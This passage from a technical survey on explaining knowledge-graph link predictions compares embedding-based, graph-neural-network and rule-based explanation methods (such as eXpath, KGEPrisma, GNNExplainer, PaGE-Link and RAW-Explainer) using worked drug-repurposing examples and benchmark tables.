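Grouping reduced the number of tests by 24% to 61%, but it made the explanations more effective in only three of the six cases. Those gains may come partly from removing more facts. For the prediction that the actor Gabourey Sidibe is a US national, the grouped explanation contains seven triples about films and a television series, while Kelpie's contains three. On DB50K, grouping could have little effect, since 91 of the 100 TransE predictions involved entities with fewer than five triples.

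d'Amato describes a later method by the same researchers, IMAGINE, which looks for facts that would strengthen a prediction if someone added them to the graph. To explain why a model predicts that Milan is in Italy, it groups Milan with Rome and Paris. The graph links this group to Italy and France through *city in*, so the method tries adding (Milan, city in, Italy) and (Milan, city in, France). IMAGINE did better than adapted versions of Kelpie and the grouped method in almost all tests. Some of its candidates are false, like the one about France, so a person has to check any fact it suggests.

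### Paths with a confidence score

A path can be easier to follow as an explanation than a set of separate triples. CrossE, an embedding model with its own explanation method, looks for paths of up to two links between the head and the tail, then for similar cases that support them. For example, the path from Nick Mason through Pink Floyd to Capitol Records is similar to the path from Ringo Starr through the Beatles to Parlophone. According to d'Amato, taking the types of entities and relations into account improved this search and reduced irrelevant explanations.

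eXpath, the method of Sun and colleagues, combines paths with removal tests. Its authors call its rules ontological, but the program mines them from the graph and needs no ontology. It finds all paths of up to three links from D to S and keeps only the order of the relations. The path D–G–E–S becomes "*targets*, *targets* in reverse, *treats*", a pattern that may cover many individual paths.

eXpath then checks whether the model seems to use the pattern. It trains a mimic of D without any of its *targets* triples and a mimic of S without any of its *treats* triples. It keeps the pattern only if the score of (D, treats, S) falls in both cases. The pattern then becomes a closed-path rule with the confidence

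confidence = (s / b) × s / (s + 10)

Here b is the number of pairs that the pattern connects, and s is the number of these pairs that *treats* also connects. With the numbers from the AnyBURL example, the rule about shared targets has a confidence of 0.4 × 40/50 = 0.32, and the rule about associated genes has 0.2 × 10/20 = 0.10. The factor s / (s + 10) lowers confidence more for rules with fewer examples.

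The score of a triple f combines all the rules it supports:

score(f) = 1 − Π (1 − confidence × weight)

Π multiplies the brackets for all these rules. The weight depends on the triple's position in the path and on the results of the mimic tests. Suppose it is 0.5 for every triple at the start or end of a path. (D, targets, G) belongs to both rules, so its score is 1 − 0.84 × 0.95 = 0.20. (E, treats, S) scores 0.16, and (G, associated with, S) scores 0.05. eXpath leaves out (E, targets, G) because it considers only triples that contain D or S. It returns up to four of the highest-scoring triples, with the rules that support them. It also uses rules about shared properties, such as the rule that anime films are in Japanese.

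Sun and colleagues tested eXpath with ComplEx, ConvE and TransE on FB15k, FB15k-237, WN18 and WN18RR, using 100 predictions for each combination of model and dataset. They removed the triples in the explanations, retrained the models and measured the drop in MRR as a share of the original MRR. For explanations of up to four triples, the drop averaged 66% for eXpath and 59% for Kelpie. For single-triple explanations, it was 49% for both eXpath and the AnyBURL explainer, 45% for Data Poisoning and 38% for Kelpie. CRIAGE, which they tested only with ComplEx and ConvE, reached 9%.

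FB15k-237 and WN18RR are more informative than FB15k and WN18, which contain the inverse links that give answers away. With up to four triples on FB15k-237, the drop averaged 35% for eXpath and 26% for Kelpie. On WN18RR, it was 93% and 90%. eXpath was also faster, averaging 26 seconds per prediction against 66 for Kelpie.

One advantage of eXpath is that it can return triples about the tail. In the Jonathan Pryce example, the film has 96 triples and Pryce has only 32, so each triple about Pryce probably matters more to the prediction. Three of eXpath's four triples were about Pryce, and removing all four reduced the MRR by almost 100%. Removing Kelpie's four triples, all about the film, reduced it by 58%.

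### Reading patterns from similar vectors

*From Latent to Lucid* presents KGEPrisma, a method from a group at the University of Bamberg and Sony AI. It assumes that a model gives similar vectors to triples with similar surroundings in the graph. In the running example, the method joins the three vectors of (D, treats, S) into one vector and finds the 40 training triples whose vectors are closest. The triple (E, treats, S) is at distance 0 because D and E have the same vector.

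From these neighbours, KGEPrisma collects pairs linked by *treats*, such as E and S. It makes false pairs, such as E and T, by swapping in random entities. For each pair, it follows short chains of links from both entities and replaces the entities along the way with their types. One resulting pattern is "the head targets a gene, and the gene is associated with the tail". The method then builds a table with a row for each pair and a column for each pattern, where each cell gives the pattern's frequency for that pair.

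An embedding model has no readable columns, but this table does. KGEPrisma trains a simple model on it to separate true pairs from false ones, and gives the most weight to the patterns that help most. It can show a pattern in three forms:

- **Rule:** if D targets a gene and the gene is associated with S, then D treats S.
- **Instance:** D targets G, and G is associated with S.
- **Analogy:** E targets G, G is associated with S, and E treats S.

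The researchers tested KGEPrisma on FB15k-237, WN18RR and Kinship, a small graph of family relations in an Aboriginal Australian community. They selected 30 predictions with an MRR of 1, removed all the triples in the explanations, and retrained the model. The table shows the MRR after retraining, averaged over ten runs, for one of three versions of KGEPrisma. A lower MRR means the removed triples mattered more to the predictions. The column "nothing removed" shows the effect of retraining alone.

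| Graph | Model | Nothing removed | Kelpie | AnyBURL explainer | KGEPrisma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | TransE | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| WN18RR | TransE | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| WN18RR | ConvE | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
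| Kinship | TransE | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Kinship | DistMult | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Kinship | ConvE | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

KGEPrisma has the best or joint best result in six of the last eight rows. No method works in the first row, where the TransE predictions mostly link an entity to itself, such as Kansas City to Kansas City. TransE can predict these links if the relation's vector is close to 0. The evidence is then spread over the relation's other triples, so removing a few triples about Kansas City changes little. On Kinship, TransE relies on inverse relations, which Kelpie finds more reliably than KGEPrisma.

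The MRR of 0.00 for DistMult, which means that the right answers typically ranked below 200th place, should be interpreted with some caution. KGEPrisma's explanations include every triple that fits the chosen pattern, so they may contain more triples than Kelpie's maximum of four, and removing more triples harms the predictions more.

On Kinship, KGEPrisma was about 10 to 20 times faster than the AnyBURL explainer and 50 to 200 times faster than Kelpie, since it retrains nothing. It takes longer in graphs with many hubs because there are more chains to follow. It measures straight-line distance between vectors, so it does not suit models with other geometries. Its explanations may also be less faithful for models that learn from literals such as text.

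### What each method needs from the graph

| Method | What it can return | Main computation | What the graph must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIAGE | One triple | A formula for each candidate | Links that point to the prediction's head or tail |
| Data Poisoning | One or more triples | Two scores for each candidate | Triples about the head |
| Kelpie | Up to four triples | Many retrainings of one vector | Triples about the head that are informative on their own |
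| AnyBURL explainer | One triple and its rule | A rule search with a time limit | Relations that recur in short patterns |
| Galárraga's method | Weighted rules | Rule mining and a regression | Relations and values that many entities share |
| Kelpie with grouping | Groups of triples | Fewer retrainings of one vector | Types and a consistent ontology |
| eXpath | Up to four triples with rules | A few retrainings and a path search | Paths of up to three links |
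| KGEPrisma | A rule, a path or an analogy | A search for neighbours and a small model | Types and short paths |

The experiments above did not test the effect of intermediate nodes, but it follows from these requirements. If the graph stores every fact as an n-ary node, eXpath's limit of three links excludes even the path from D through G to S, as the same limit does for rule miners. KGEPrisma's longest patterns in the tests also had three links.

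Grouping by type can instead produce groups that are too broad or too narrow. If drug D appears in five treatments of different diseases, all five nodes have the type *treatment*. The coarsest grouping merges them and shows only that D is the drug in some treatments. The finest grouping can separate them by disease, but that leaves little to group. Giving the nodes more specific types, such as *treatment of an infection*, could produce more useful groups.

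## How are predictions from graph neural networks explained?

A graph neural network takes the graph as input, so an explanation method can remove some triples and rerun the trained network to check whether the prediction changes, without retraining. Most explanation methods for these networks search efficiently for the triples that preserve the prediction.

### How GNNExplainer works

*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method that most later methods build on. It starts from the computation graph, the part of the graph that can affect the prediction. For (D, treats, S) in the one-layer R-GCN example, the computation graph consists of (D, targets, G), (G, associated with, S) and (E, treats, S).

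GNNExplainer looks for a small set K of these triples that has the highest mutual information with the prediction Y:

MI(Y, K) = H(Y) − H(Y | K)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no prediction it is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and falls to 0 as the probability approaches 0 or 1. H(Y) doesn't depend on K, so the best K is the one that makes the prediction least uncertain. In the example, removing (D, targets, G) lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.57, which raises the entropy from 0.53 to 0.98 bits.

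To explain a particular answer, Ying and colleagues minimise −log P(answer | K), which falls as the kept triples make that answer more probable. Minimising uncertainty alone would not be enough, because some triples could make the network certain that D does not treat S.

Three triples have only eight subsets, but 50 triples have more than 10¹⁵. GNNExplainer avoids testing them one by one by giving each triple a mask value between 0 and 1 and multiplying the triple's contribution by it. The values start out random. At each step, the program runs the network on the masked graph and shifts the values slightly to reduce this loss:

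loss = −log P(answer | masked graph) + λ₁ × (sum of the mask values) + λ₂ × (entropy of the mask values)

The network's weights stay fixed. After a set number of steps, the program discards the triples with low mask values, and the remaining triples form the explanation.

Without the size penalty, λ₁, the mask could keep everything. The entropy penalty, λ₂, pushes each value towards 0 or 1. A triple with a value of 0.5 would contribute at half strength, which corresponds to no real graph. With natural logarithms, the entropy penalty is 0.69 for a value of 0.5, 0.20 for 0.95 and zero for 0 or 1.

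The table gives the loss for several sets of kept triples, with all mask values at 0 or 1.

| Kept triples | Probability | −log P | Loss, λ₁ = 0.05 | Loss, λ₁ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| (D, targets, G), (G, associated with, S) | 0.87 | 0.14 | **0.24** | 0.44 |
| (D, targets, G), (E, treats, S) | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| (G, associated with, S), (E, treats, S) | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
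| (D, targets, G) | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.30 | **0.40** |
| None | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The best explanation is the chain from D through G to S with the smaller penalty, but only (D, targets, G) with the larger one. The network and the prediction are the same in both cases, so the explanation depends partly on a setting that the user chooses. The search may also miss the best set of triples, because replacing whole triples with mask values relies on an assumption (convexity) that neural networks don't satisfy. Ying and colleagues found that the search usually gave good results anyway.

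Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on artificial graphs with planted patterns, such as 80 "houses" of five nodes attached to a random network. A node's label depended on its place in the pattern, so the right explanation was known. GNNExplainer was on average 17.1% more accurate than the alternatives, gradients and attention weights, and up to 43.0% more accurate on the hardest graph. In molecules, it picked out chemical groups known to cause mutations. For link prediction, they propose learning one mask for each end of the link, but they tested only node and graph classification.

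### What GNNExplainer misses on a knowledge graph

In its basic form, GNNExplainer has one mask value for each pair of linked nodes. If a graph contains both (D, binds, G) and (D, inhibits, G), one value covers both, so the explanation can't show which mattered. Ying and colleagues suggest in a footnote using a separate set of values for each link type. *RAW-Explainer* (Kubo, Lamichhane and Difallah, 2025) still lists relation types and direction among the things such methods don't readily handle.

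The kept triples also may not connect the drug to the disease. When GNNExplainer explains a single node's label, every triple that can affect the node is connected to it by a chain of links, so the explanation tends to be connected. But a predicted link has two ends, and a triple can affect the prediction through just one of them. This happens in the table with the larger penalty, where the explanation doesn't include S. The explanation may well be faithful, since D's vector depends heavily on G, but a pharmacologist can't learn from it how D could act on S.

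*Extending the Nested Model for User-Centric XAI*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, describes the design of DrugExplorer, a tool for experts who look for new uses of existing drugs. The designers' first prototype, for SARS-CoV-2, used GNNExplainer. After feedback from experts, they replaced this kind of explanation with paths from the drug to the disease, grouped by the types of nodes along them.

### Paths from the drug to the disease

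PaGE-Link, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) present in *PaGE-Link*, changes GNNExplainer's search so that the result is a set of paths. It first takes the neighbourhood of D and S and repeatedly removes nodes with fewer than a chosen number of links, since a dead end can't be part of a path. It never removes D or S themselves. Then it learns a mask with separate values for each relation and adds a term to the loss that raises the mask values on the five best paths and lowers all others. The score of a path is

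score = Σ ( log(mask value of the link) − log(number of links of the node it leads to) )

The second term penalises hubs. A link with a mask value of 0.9 lowers the score by 1.2 (in natural logarithms) if it leads to a node with 3 links, and by 8.1 if it leads to a node with 3,000 links. Zhang and colleagues justify this with the example of an online shop that recommends vanilla ice cream to someone who bought vanilla cookies. A path through the attribute *vanilla* is informative, but a path through *grocery* is not, because *grocery* connects to a huge number of products.

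The methods were tested by explaining an R-GCN's predictions on two graphs where the correct explanations are known, a citation network with added links and an artificial graph of users and products. The table shows how well each method's mask separated the correct links from the others (AUC). GNNExplainer learns a new mask for each prediction, whereas PGExplainer trains a small network once to produce masks for all predictions.

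| Graph | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | PaGE-Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0.829 | 0.586 | 0.928 |
| Users and products | 0.608 | 0.578 | 0.954 |

The test favours PaGE-Link. Zhang and colleagues added a link between two nodes wherever a short path through nodes with few links connected them, and counted these paths as the correct explanations. PaGE-Link searches for this kind of path. People also preferred its explanations, choosing them in 78.79% of 340 responses, but this measures how plausible the explanations seem to people, not how faithfully they reflect the model.

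The penalty on hubs can even make an explanation less faithful. If a network ranks S highly only because S is a hub, PaGE-Link will still return the most specific path it can find, which makes the prediction look better supported than it is.

### Connected subgraphs

A single path can leave out a fact needed to explain a prediction. *KGExplainer* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prediction that Alibaba competes with JD.com. The path shows that both companies invest in retail, but that doesn't make them competitors unless they also operate in the same country. A connected subgraph can also include the fact that both are in China.

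KGExplainer explains embedding models, so it has to retrain, but only on a small part of the graph. It removes each neighbour of the head in turn, adjusts the vectors and measures how much the prediction's score changes. It keeps the most important neighbours, usually two, and repeats the step from each of them until it reaches the tail. The explanation is connected because every new entity is a neighbour of one already chosen. KE-X also explains embedding models, but according to Ma and colleagues it returns isolated facts, as Kelpie does.

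To compare methods, Ma and colleagues trained a graph neural network to imitate the embedding model's scores, then gave it only the explanation. Their measure combines the share of the model's first-place answers that the network recovers with the share of the network's own first-place answers that are right. On FB15k-237, KGExplainer scored 84% for RotatE, against 66% for PaGE-Link and 37% for Kelpie. However, randomly chosen paths between the head and the tail also scored well above Kelpie, at 55%. Simply connecting the head and the tail therefore seems to raise the score, perhaps because the imitating network learned from connected subgraphs.

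The strongest recent results on relational graphs come from RAW-Explainer, by Kubo and colleagues. It explains the predictions of NBFNet, which learns to combine paths. A small network scores each triple from five vectors: the triple's head, relation and tail, and the question's head and relation. The same triple can therefore get different scores for the questions (D, treats, ?) and (D, causes, ?).

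To keep the explanation connected, the program simulates a random walk that starts at D and the top predicted answers, follows highly scored triples and keeps jumping back to the start. Training rewards triples between the nodes the walk visits most.

RAW-Explainer also addresses the problem that a graph with missing links may be unlike anything the network was trained on. NBFNet was trained on 272,115 triples in FB15k-237, but an explanation may contain only 25. Kubo and colleagues therefore train a second network on graphs with many triples missing, mostly far from the question, and use it to evaluate the masks.

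The final test measured how highly the original NBFNet ranked the right answer when given only the explanation. RAW-Explainer had the best MRR on FB15k-237, WN18RR, NELL-995 and YAGO3-10 for most explanation sizes between 25 and 1,000 triples. On FB15k-237, PGExplainer was better at 25 and 50 triples, the sizes closest to what a person can read. The table shows how many minutes each method took to explain the whole test set. Power-Link is a path method like PaGE-Link.

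| Method | WN18RR | FB15k-237 | NELL-995 | YAGO3-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 109 | 1,663 | 90 | 429 |
| PGExplainer | 6 | 48 | 4 | 28 |
| PaGE-Link | 172 | 940 | 700 | 2,238 |
| Power-Link | 166 | 9,577 | 127 | 183 |
| RAW-Explainer | 17 | 128 | 14 | 91 |

PGExplainer is faster, but its explanations are more fragmented. At 1,000 triples on WN18RR, they averaged 8.7 separate parts, compared with 1.4 for RAW-Explainer.

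A plain random walk, which learns nothing about the network, matched or beat several of the learned methods on WN18RR and NELL-995, so much of what these methods recover may be triples near the question that would help almost any model. RAW-Explainer is designed to preserve the true answer rather than the network's own answer, so it is better suited to explaining why a fact is predictable than why the network made a mistake.

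Some methods include node types in the masks through meta-paths, which are sequences of types and relations such as drug–targets–gene–associated with–disease. *Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?* (2026) adapts GNNExplainer to learn a separate mask for each meta-path. *HiSE* (2026) weights both individual links and whole meta-paths. An explanation can then show which kind of connection mattered as well as which links.

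### Saliency maps

An approach that needs less computation uses gradients. A gradient measures how fast the score changes when an input number changes slightly. In the running example, raising the first number of G's starting vector from 1 to 1.1 raises the score of (D, treats, S) by about 0.15, so the gradient for that number is 1.5. A saliency map takes the absolute value of the gradient for every input. Summing these values over both positions of each vector gives 2.80 for D, 1.78 for G, 0.75 for S and 0.38 for E.

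*Explaining Graph Neural Network Predictions for Drug Repurposing* (Loesch, Yang and colleagues) uses saliency maps to explain predicted treatments for Alzheimer's disease. The graph, DRKG, combines six sources, including Hetionet, and has about 97,000 entities and over 5 million links. The program ranks genes by their saliency scores and collects the pathways, diseases and drugs linked to each gene. It then scores each of these links by adding the scores of its two nodes, and returns the highest-scoring ones.

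The explanation for donepezil included its binding to two enzymes that break down acetylcholine, a chemical messenger the drug is meant to preserve. The explanation for memantine included a glutamate receptor the drug blocks. Both agree with the accepted mechanisms. But the explanations also included enzymes that only metabolise the drugs, which doesn't explain why the drugs help. The researchers explained only correct predictions and did not formally evaluate the explanations.

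Node scores don't identify which triples affect a prediction. In the running example, adding the node scores gives 4.58 for (D, targets, G), 2.53 for (G, associated with, S) and 2.15 for (E, targets, G). The explanation could therefore include (E, targets, G), although deleting it would not change the prediction's score, because it lies outside the computation graph. (E, treats, S) does affect the prediction's score but could not appear in the explanation, because the procedure collects only triples about genes.

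### Describing a whole class in ontology terms

The methods so far explain one prediction at a time. Suppose instead that a node classifier labels some drugs as candidates for muscle diseases, and a researcher wants to know what it responds to in general. An ontology language can state the answer as a class expression:

Drug ⊓ ∃targets.(Gene ⊓ ∃associated with.MuscleDisease)

This expression describes a drug that targets a gene associated with a muscle disease. The symbol ⊓ means "and", and ∃targets.X means "has at least one *targets* link to an X". A program can check any drug against the expression, so it works as a classifier. Its fidelity is the share of nodes on which it agrees with the network. If the network labels 20 of 100 drugs as candidates, and the expression covers 18 of those and 2 others, they agree on 96 drugs and the fidelity is 0.96. An expression that covers no drugs would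 still get 0.80, so interpreting fidelity requires knowing the share of positive labels.

Köhler and Heindorf (2024), in *Utilizing Description Logics for Global Explanations of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks*, search for such expressions directly. They describe an earlier approach that runs a local method such as GNNExplainer and then learns expressions from its results. Their own program starts with random short expressions, adds a condition to each, keeps the best 10,000 and repeats this ten times.

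They compared two ways of choosing the best expression. One picks the expression with the highest fidelity on a separate graph. The other generates small artificial graphs that fit each expression and picks the expression whose graphs give the highest network output. The test graph was again a random network with planted house motifs, and the classifier had to identify which nodes of type B belonged to a house.

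| The program chose the expression by | Fidelity | Match with the planted house | Highest network output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Network output | 0.50 | 0.45 | 12.52 |

About half of the B nodes were in houses, so a fidelity of 0.50 is no better than labelling them all the same way. The expressions that produced high outputs were long lists of conditions that did not describe the nodes the network had learned to recognise. A description of the network's ideal input can therefore be a poor description of its behaviour on real data.

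The logic they used has no "or", no "not" and no counting, so it can't express "a drug that targets at least two such genes". All links in the test had the same relation, so the result doesn't show how well the search handles many relations. The program is also limited to the types in the graph. If every disease has only the type *disease*, it can't find the expression about muscle diseases, even if the network recognises them well.

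### A worked case: drugs for a rare disease

In *Knowledge Graphs and Explainable AI for Drug Repurposing on Rare Diseases*, Perdomo-Quinteiro, Wolstencroft and colleagues present rd-explainer, which predicts which existing drugs could treat the symptoms of a rare disease. Their main case is Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which results from faults in the *DMD* gene. They built two graphs from two drug databases and a database of genes, symptoms and diseases in several species. Graph A started from the disease and its gene, and has 10,786 nodes and about 94,000 links. Graph B started from the disease, its gene and 27 symptoms, and has 83,665 nodes and nearly 2 million links. Both have eight types of node, including drugs, genes, gene variants and biological processes.

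The model first uses edge2vec to give each node a vector, based on random walks that take the types of links into account. A two-layer graph neural network, GraphSAGE, then combines each node's vector with the average of its neighbours' vectors. The score for a drug and a symptom is the dot product of their final vectors. On hidden links, the model reached an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) of 0.92 on graph A and 0.94 on graph B.

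To explain a prediction, the program takes these steps:

1. It collects the direct neighbourhood of the drug and the symptom. A wider search would reach hubs and bring in too many nodes.
2. GNNExplainer learns a mask, and the program keeps at most the 15 links with the highest values.
3. The program checks whether these links contain a path from the drug to the symptom. If not, it runs GNNExplainer again, up to ten times, and returns the last result if no run succeeds.
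4. It draws the result as a graph with the names and types of the nodes and the relations between them.

The researchers explained the top three drugs for seven symptoms on each graph, 42 predictions in all. The explanation connected the drug to the symptom for 15 of 21 predictions on graph A and 6 of 21 on graph B. The researchers attribute the difference to the denser links in graph B, where a path is less likely to remain in the top 15. The explanation was connected for 13 of the 19 predictions that the medical literature supported, and for 3 of the 10 where the literature advised against the drug.

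The researchers judged 17 of the 21 connected explanations biologically sensible, but found only one of them described in the literature. One explanation they rejected was for the prediction that disopyramide could treat muscular dystrophy. The drug treats urinary incontinence, which faults in the *DMD* gene can cause, and the gene is also linked to muscular dystrophy. But the drug may treat incontinence that has another cause.

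One of the sensible explanations was that doxorubicin targets the gene *CHRM1*, which interacts with *DAG1*, which causes respiratory insufficiency. However, the literature contained evidence against using the drug for this symptom. The path shows that the drug and the symptom are connected, but not whether the drug helps or harms.

Connected explanations are also weaker evidence than they seem, because GNNExplainer gives different results when it is rerun on the same prediction. Averaging several masks or training them for longer didn't solve this. Ten runs produced at least one connecting path about half the time, which is what we would expect if each run had an independent 7% chance of producing one. Rerunning until a path appears selects for plausible explanations, and a path that appears in one run out of ten may have little to do with the prediction.

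The explanations may also be unfaithful because GNNExplainer masks only the links through which GraphSAGE passes information, while much of the evidence for a prediction can be in the starting vectors from edge2vec. In the researchers' comparison, edge2vec alone reached an F1 score of 0.90, GraphSAGE alone 0.62 and the combination 0.94, and they conclude that most of the performance comes from edge2vec. When GNNExplainer removes (D, targets, G), the vectors of D and G still reflect the random walks that used this link during training.

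## Can a model be built so that its reasons can be read from it?

The alternative to post-hoc methods such as Kelpie and GNNExplainer is to design a model whose reasoning a reader can follow. Rule learners predict with if–then rules. Some researchers restrict graph neural networks so that a list of rules describes them exactly. Others train agents that reach an answer by walking through the graph, or build vectors from parts with known meanings.

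### Mining a rule and computing its confidence

AMIE and AnyBURL search a graph for rules, then use them to predict missing facts. To illustrate, we add a third drug, F, to the running example, with the facts (F, targets, G), (F, treats, S) and (F, treats, U), where U is another disease.

AnyBURL generalises from paths in the graph. From the known triple (E, treats, S) and the path from E through G to S, it learns the closed-path rule that if X targets A and A is associated with Y, then X treats Y.

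To compute the rule's confidence, the program lists the pairs that meet the condition and counts how many also meet the conclusion. D, E and F all target G, so the condition holds for (D, S), (E, S) and (F, S). The graph has *treats* links for the last two pairs, so the confidence is 2/3, or 0.67. The pair (D, S) lowers the confidence, although the missing triple may be true.

AMIE works in the other direction. It starts with only the conclusion "X treats Y", adds one link at a time to the condition, and keeps the rules with enough examples. It can also leave drugs with no known *treats* link out of the confidence calculation, because the graph may lack data on them. This excludes D and raises the confidence to 2/2.

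| Condition for "X treats Y" | Pairs that meet it | Known treatments | Confidence | Confidence without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X targets A, and A is associated with Y | (D, S), (E, S), (F, S) | 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| X and another drug Z both target A, and Z treats Y | (D, S), (D, U), (E, S), (E, U), (F, S) | 2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

AnyBURL also learns rules that name entities, as *Scalable and interpretable rule-based link prediction for large heterogeneous knowledge graphs* (2020) explains. One form is "any drug that targets G treats S". Another is "any drug that targets anything treats S". If AnyBURL bases a prediction on the second form, the reader learns little more than that many drugs treat S.

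### Many rules behind one score

Both rules in the table suggest S as an answer to (D, treats, ?), and the second also suggests U. The program has to turn the rules' confidences into one score per answer. *On the Aggregation of Rules for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2023) defines the two most common ways to do this.

Max aggregation uses only the most confident rule. S scores 0.67 and U scores 0.40. One rule and two triples fully explain the score of S, and this rule produced the score, unlike a rule from the AnyBURL explainer.

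Scoring each answer by its best rule alone leaves out all other evidence. If the graph lacked (G, associated with, S), the table's second rule would give S and U the same score of 0.40, although E and F both support S and only F supports U. *SAFRAN* (2021) describes breaking such ties by comparing the next-best rules.

Noisy-or aggregation combines all the rules as if they were independent:

score = 1 − Π (1 − confidence)

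With noisy-or, S scores 1 − 0.33 × 0.60 = 0.80. Suppose the graph also stores a *binds* link for every *targets* link. AnyBURL then learns a third rule, with *binds* in place of *targets* and the same confidence of 0.67. The noisy-or score of S rises to 0.93 without any new evidence, while the max score stays at 0.67. Most rules from real graphs overlap in this way, which is why noisy-or has done worse than max in tests, according to *SAFRAN*. Storing the same fact under several relations therefore distorts the scores of a rule learner that uses noisy-or.

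*Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion with GNNs and Rules* (2023) uses a graph neural network to score the five most confident rule instances for an answer. A reader can inspect the five instances but not how the network weighted them, so the model still needs an explanation method.

Rule learners are also less accurate than the best embedding models on the usual benchmarks. The table gives average MRRs from Méroué and colleagues' 2026 comparison of 12 link predictors.

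| Model | WN18RR | FB15k-237 | CoDEx-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| AnyBURL | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| TransE | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| RotatE | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| ComplEx | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| RESCAL | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| NBFNet | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

AnyBURL comes close to the embedding models on WN18RR, where short patterns explain much of the graph, but trails them by about 0.1 on FB15k-237. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the rule learners because they ran on default settings, while most of the embedding models used settings that earlier researchers had tuned. Tied answers also received the worst rank in their group, and ties are common when a single rule suggests many answers.

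### Graph neural networks that a list of rules can replace

A rule is sound for a network if, on every possible graph, the network predicts everything that the rule predicts. If a list of sound rules also covers all of the network's predictions, the list is equivalent to the network and can replace it. By contrast, the class expressions that Köhler and Heindorf search for only approximate a network.

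Ordinary training doesn't produce networks like this. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024) tested networks that sum over neighbours and found no sound rules after normal training, even on data generated from simple rules. Setting small weights to zero step by step made more rules sound but lowered accuracy.

Reading rules from most networks is difficult because a rule must hold whatever else is in the graph, while an additional fact can lower these networks' scores. The R-GCN of the running example has no negative weights, but it averages over neighbours. Suppose D also targets a second gene, whose vector is (0, 0). The average of D's neighbours falls from (1, 3) to (0.5, 1.5), and the score of (D, treats, S) falls from 2 to 1.15. If the network took the largest value at each position instead, the result would still be (1, 3) and the score would stay at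 2.

In *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs*, Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues allow no negative weights, take the maximum over neighbours, and use only activation functions that never decrease as their input increases. They proved that every such network has an equivalent list of rules. To check a rule, the program builds a small graph containing only the rule's condition, with a new entity for each variable, and runs the network on it. If the conclusion appears in the output, the rule is sound, because under these restrictions further facts can't remove it.

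Their networks learned, for example, that siblinghood is mutual and that an athlete who led a team also played for it. On the largest of four samples of FB15k-237, the researchers extracted 8,464 rules with one condition and 82,003 with two, while AnyBURL learned 3,574 rules from the same sample. The full list is too long to read, but for a single prediction a reader needs only the rules whose conditions are met. The rules with one or two conditions reproduced nearly all of the networks' predictions, with recall (the share of true facts found) only 1.6% lower on average.

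The design also limits the network to predicting links between entities that already share a fact. In the running example, no triple contains both D and S, so no network of this kind can predict (D, treats, S). On the four samples of FB15k-237, at least 98% of the predicted facts were right, but the networks found only 33–41% of the hidden ones. When the researchers hid only links between pairs that also shared another fact, the networks found 70–80%. To use such a network for drugs, a designer would have to add a direct relation between drugs and diseases, such as *tested for*.

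*Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) removed this limit by scoring pairs of final vectors, as R-GCN does. The scoring function must also never decrease when its inputs increase. DistMult and RESCAL, which learns a matrix for each relation, can meet this condition, but TransE can't because it subtracts one vector from another.

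Their network can predict (D, treats, S), but the rule behind the prediction is weaker than the chain through G suggests. The network computes the vectors of D and S separately from types and links, so the part of the rule about D and the part about S can't share a variable. The chain becomes "if X targets some A, and some B is associated with Y, then X treats Y", where A and B can be different genes. If the rule about a shared gene is sound for the network, so is this broader rule, which links every drug that has a target to every disease that has an associated gene. The chain D–G–S would then be a plausible explanation of the prediction but not a faithful one, because the prediction doesn't depend on the gene being shared.

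With more specific types, a rule could require that X targets a kinase gene and that a kinase gene is associated with Y, which would at least narrow the choice of genes.

The next table compares ordinary and restricted networks that take the maximum over neighbours and use RESCAL. Accuracy is the share of test triples that the network classified correctly as true or false. The researchers measured the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) on validation data. AUPRC doesn't depend on the cut-off between true and false.

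| Data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, restricted | AUPRC, ordinary | AUPRC, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word graph with planted hierarchy rules | 92.7% | 88.6% | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Word graph with planted mixed rules | 78.0% | 73.2% | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Sample of WN18RR | 91.5% | 95.8% | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Sample of FB15k-237 | 58.8% | 91.0% | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Sample of NELL-995 | 58.9% | 70.6% | 0.91 | 0.54 |

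Morris and colleagues conclude that the restriction rarely hurts and sometimes helps, although the AUPRC fell in every row. On the FB15k-237 sample, the ordinary network accepted 97% of the true triples, but only 55% of the triples it accepted were true. Its cut-off, chosen on the validation data, was evidently too low for the test data. Part of the restricted network's 32-point gain in accuracy may therefore come from a better cut-off rather than a better model.

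The extracted rules can also expose a bad model. For a network trained on the NELL-995 sample with another scoring function, NAM, 970 of the 980 possible one-condition rules were sound. The network found every true fact in the test only because it accepted almost everything. Choosing DistMult also affects the rules, because its score stays the same when head and tail swap places. Any rule that concludes "X treats Y" therefore also holds with the conclusion "Y treats X".

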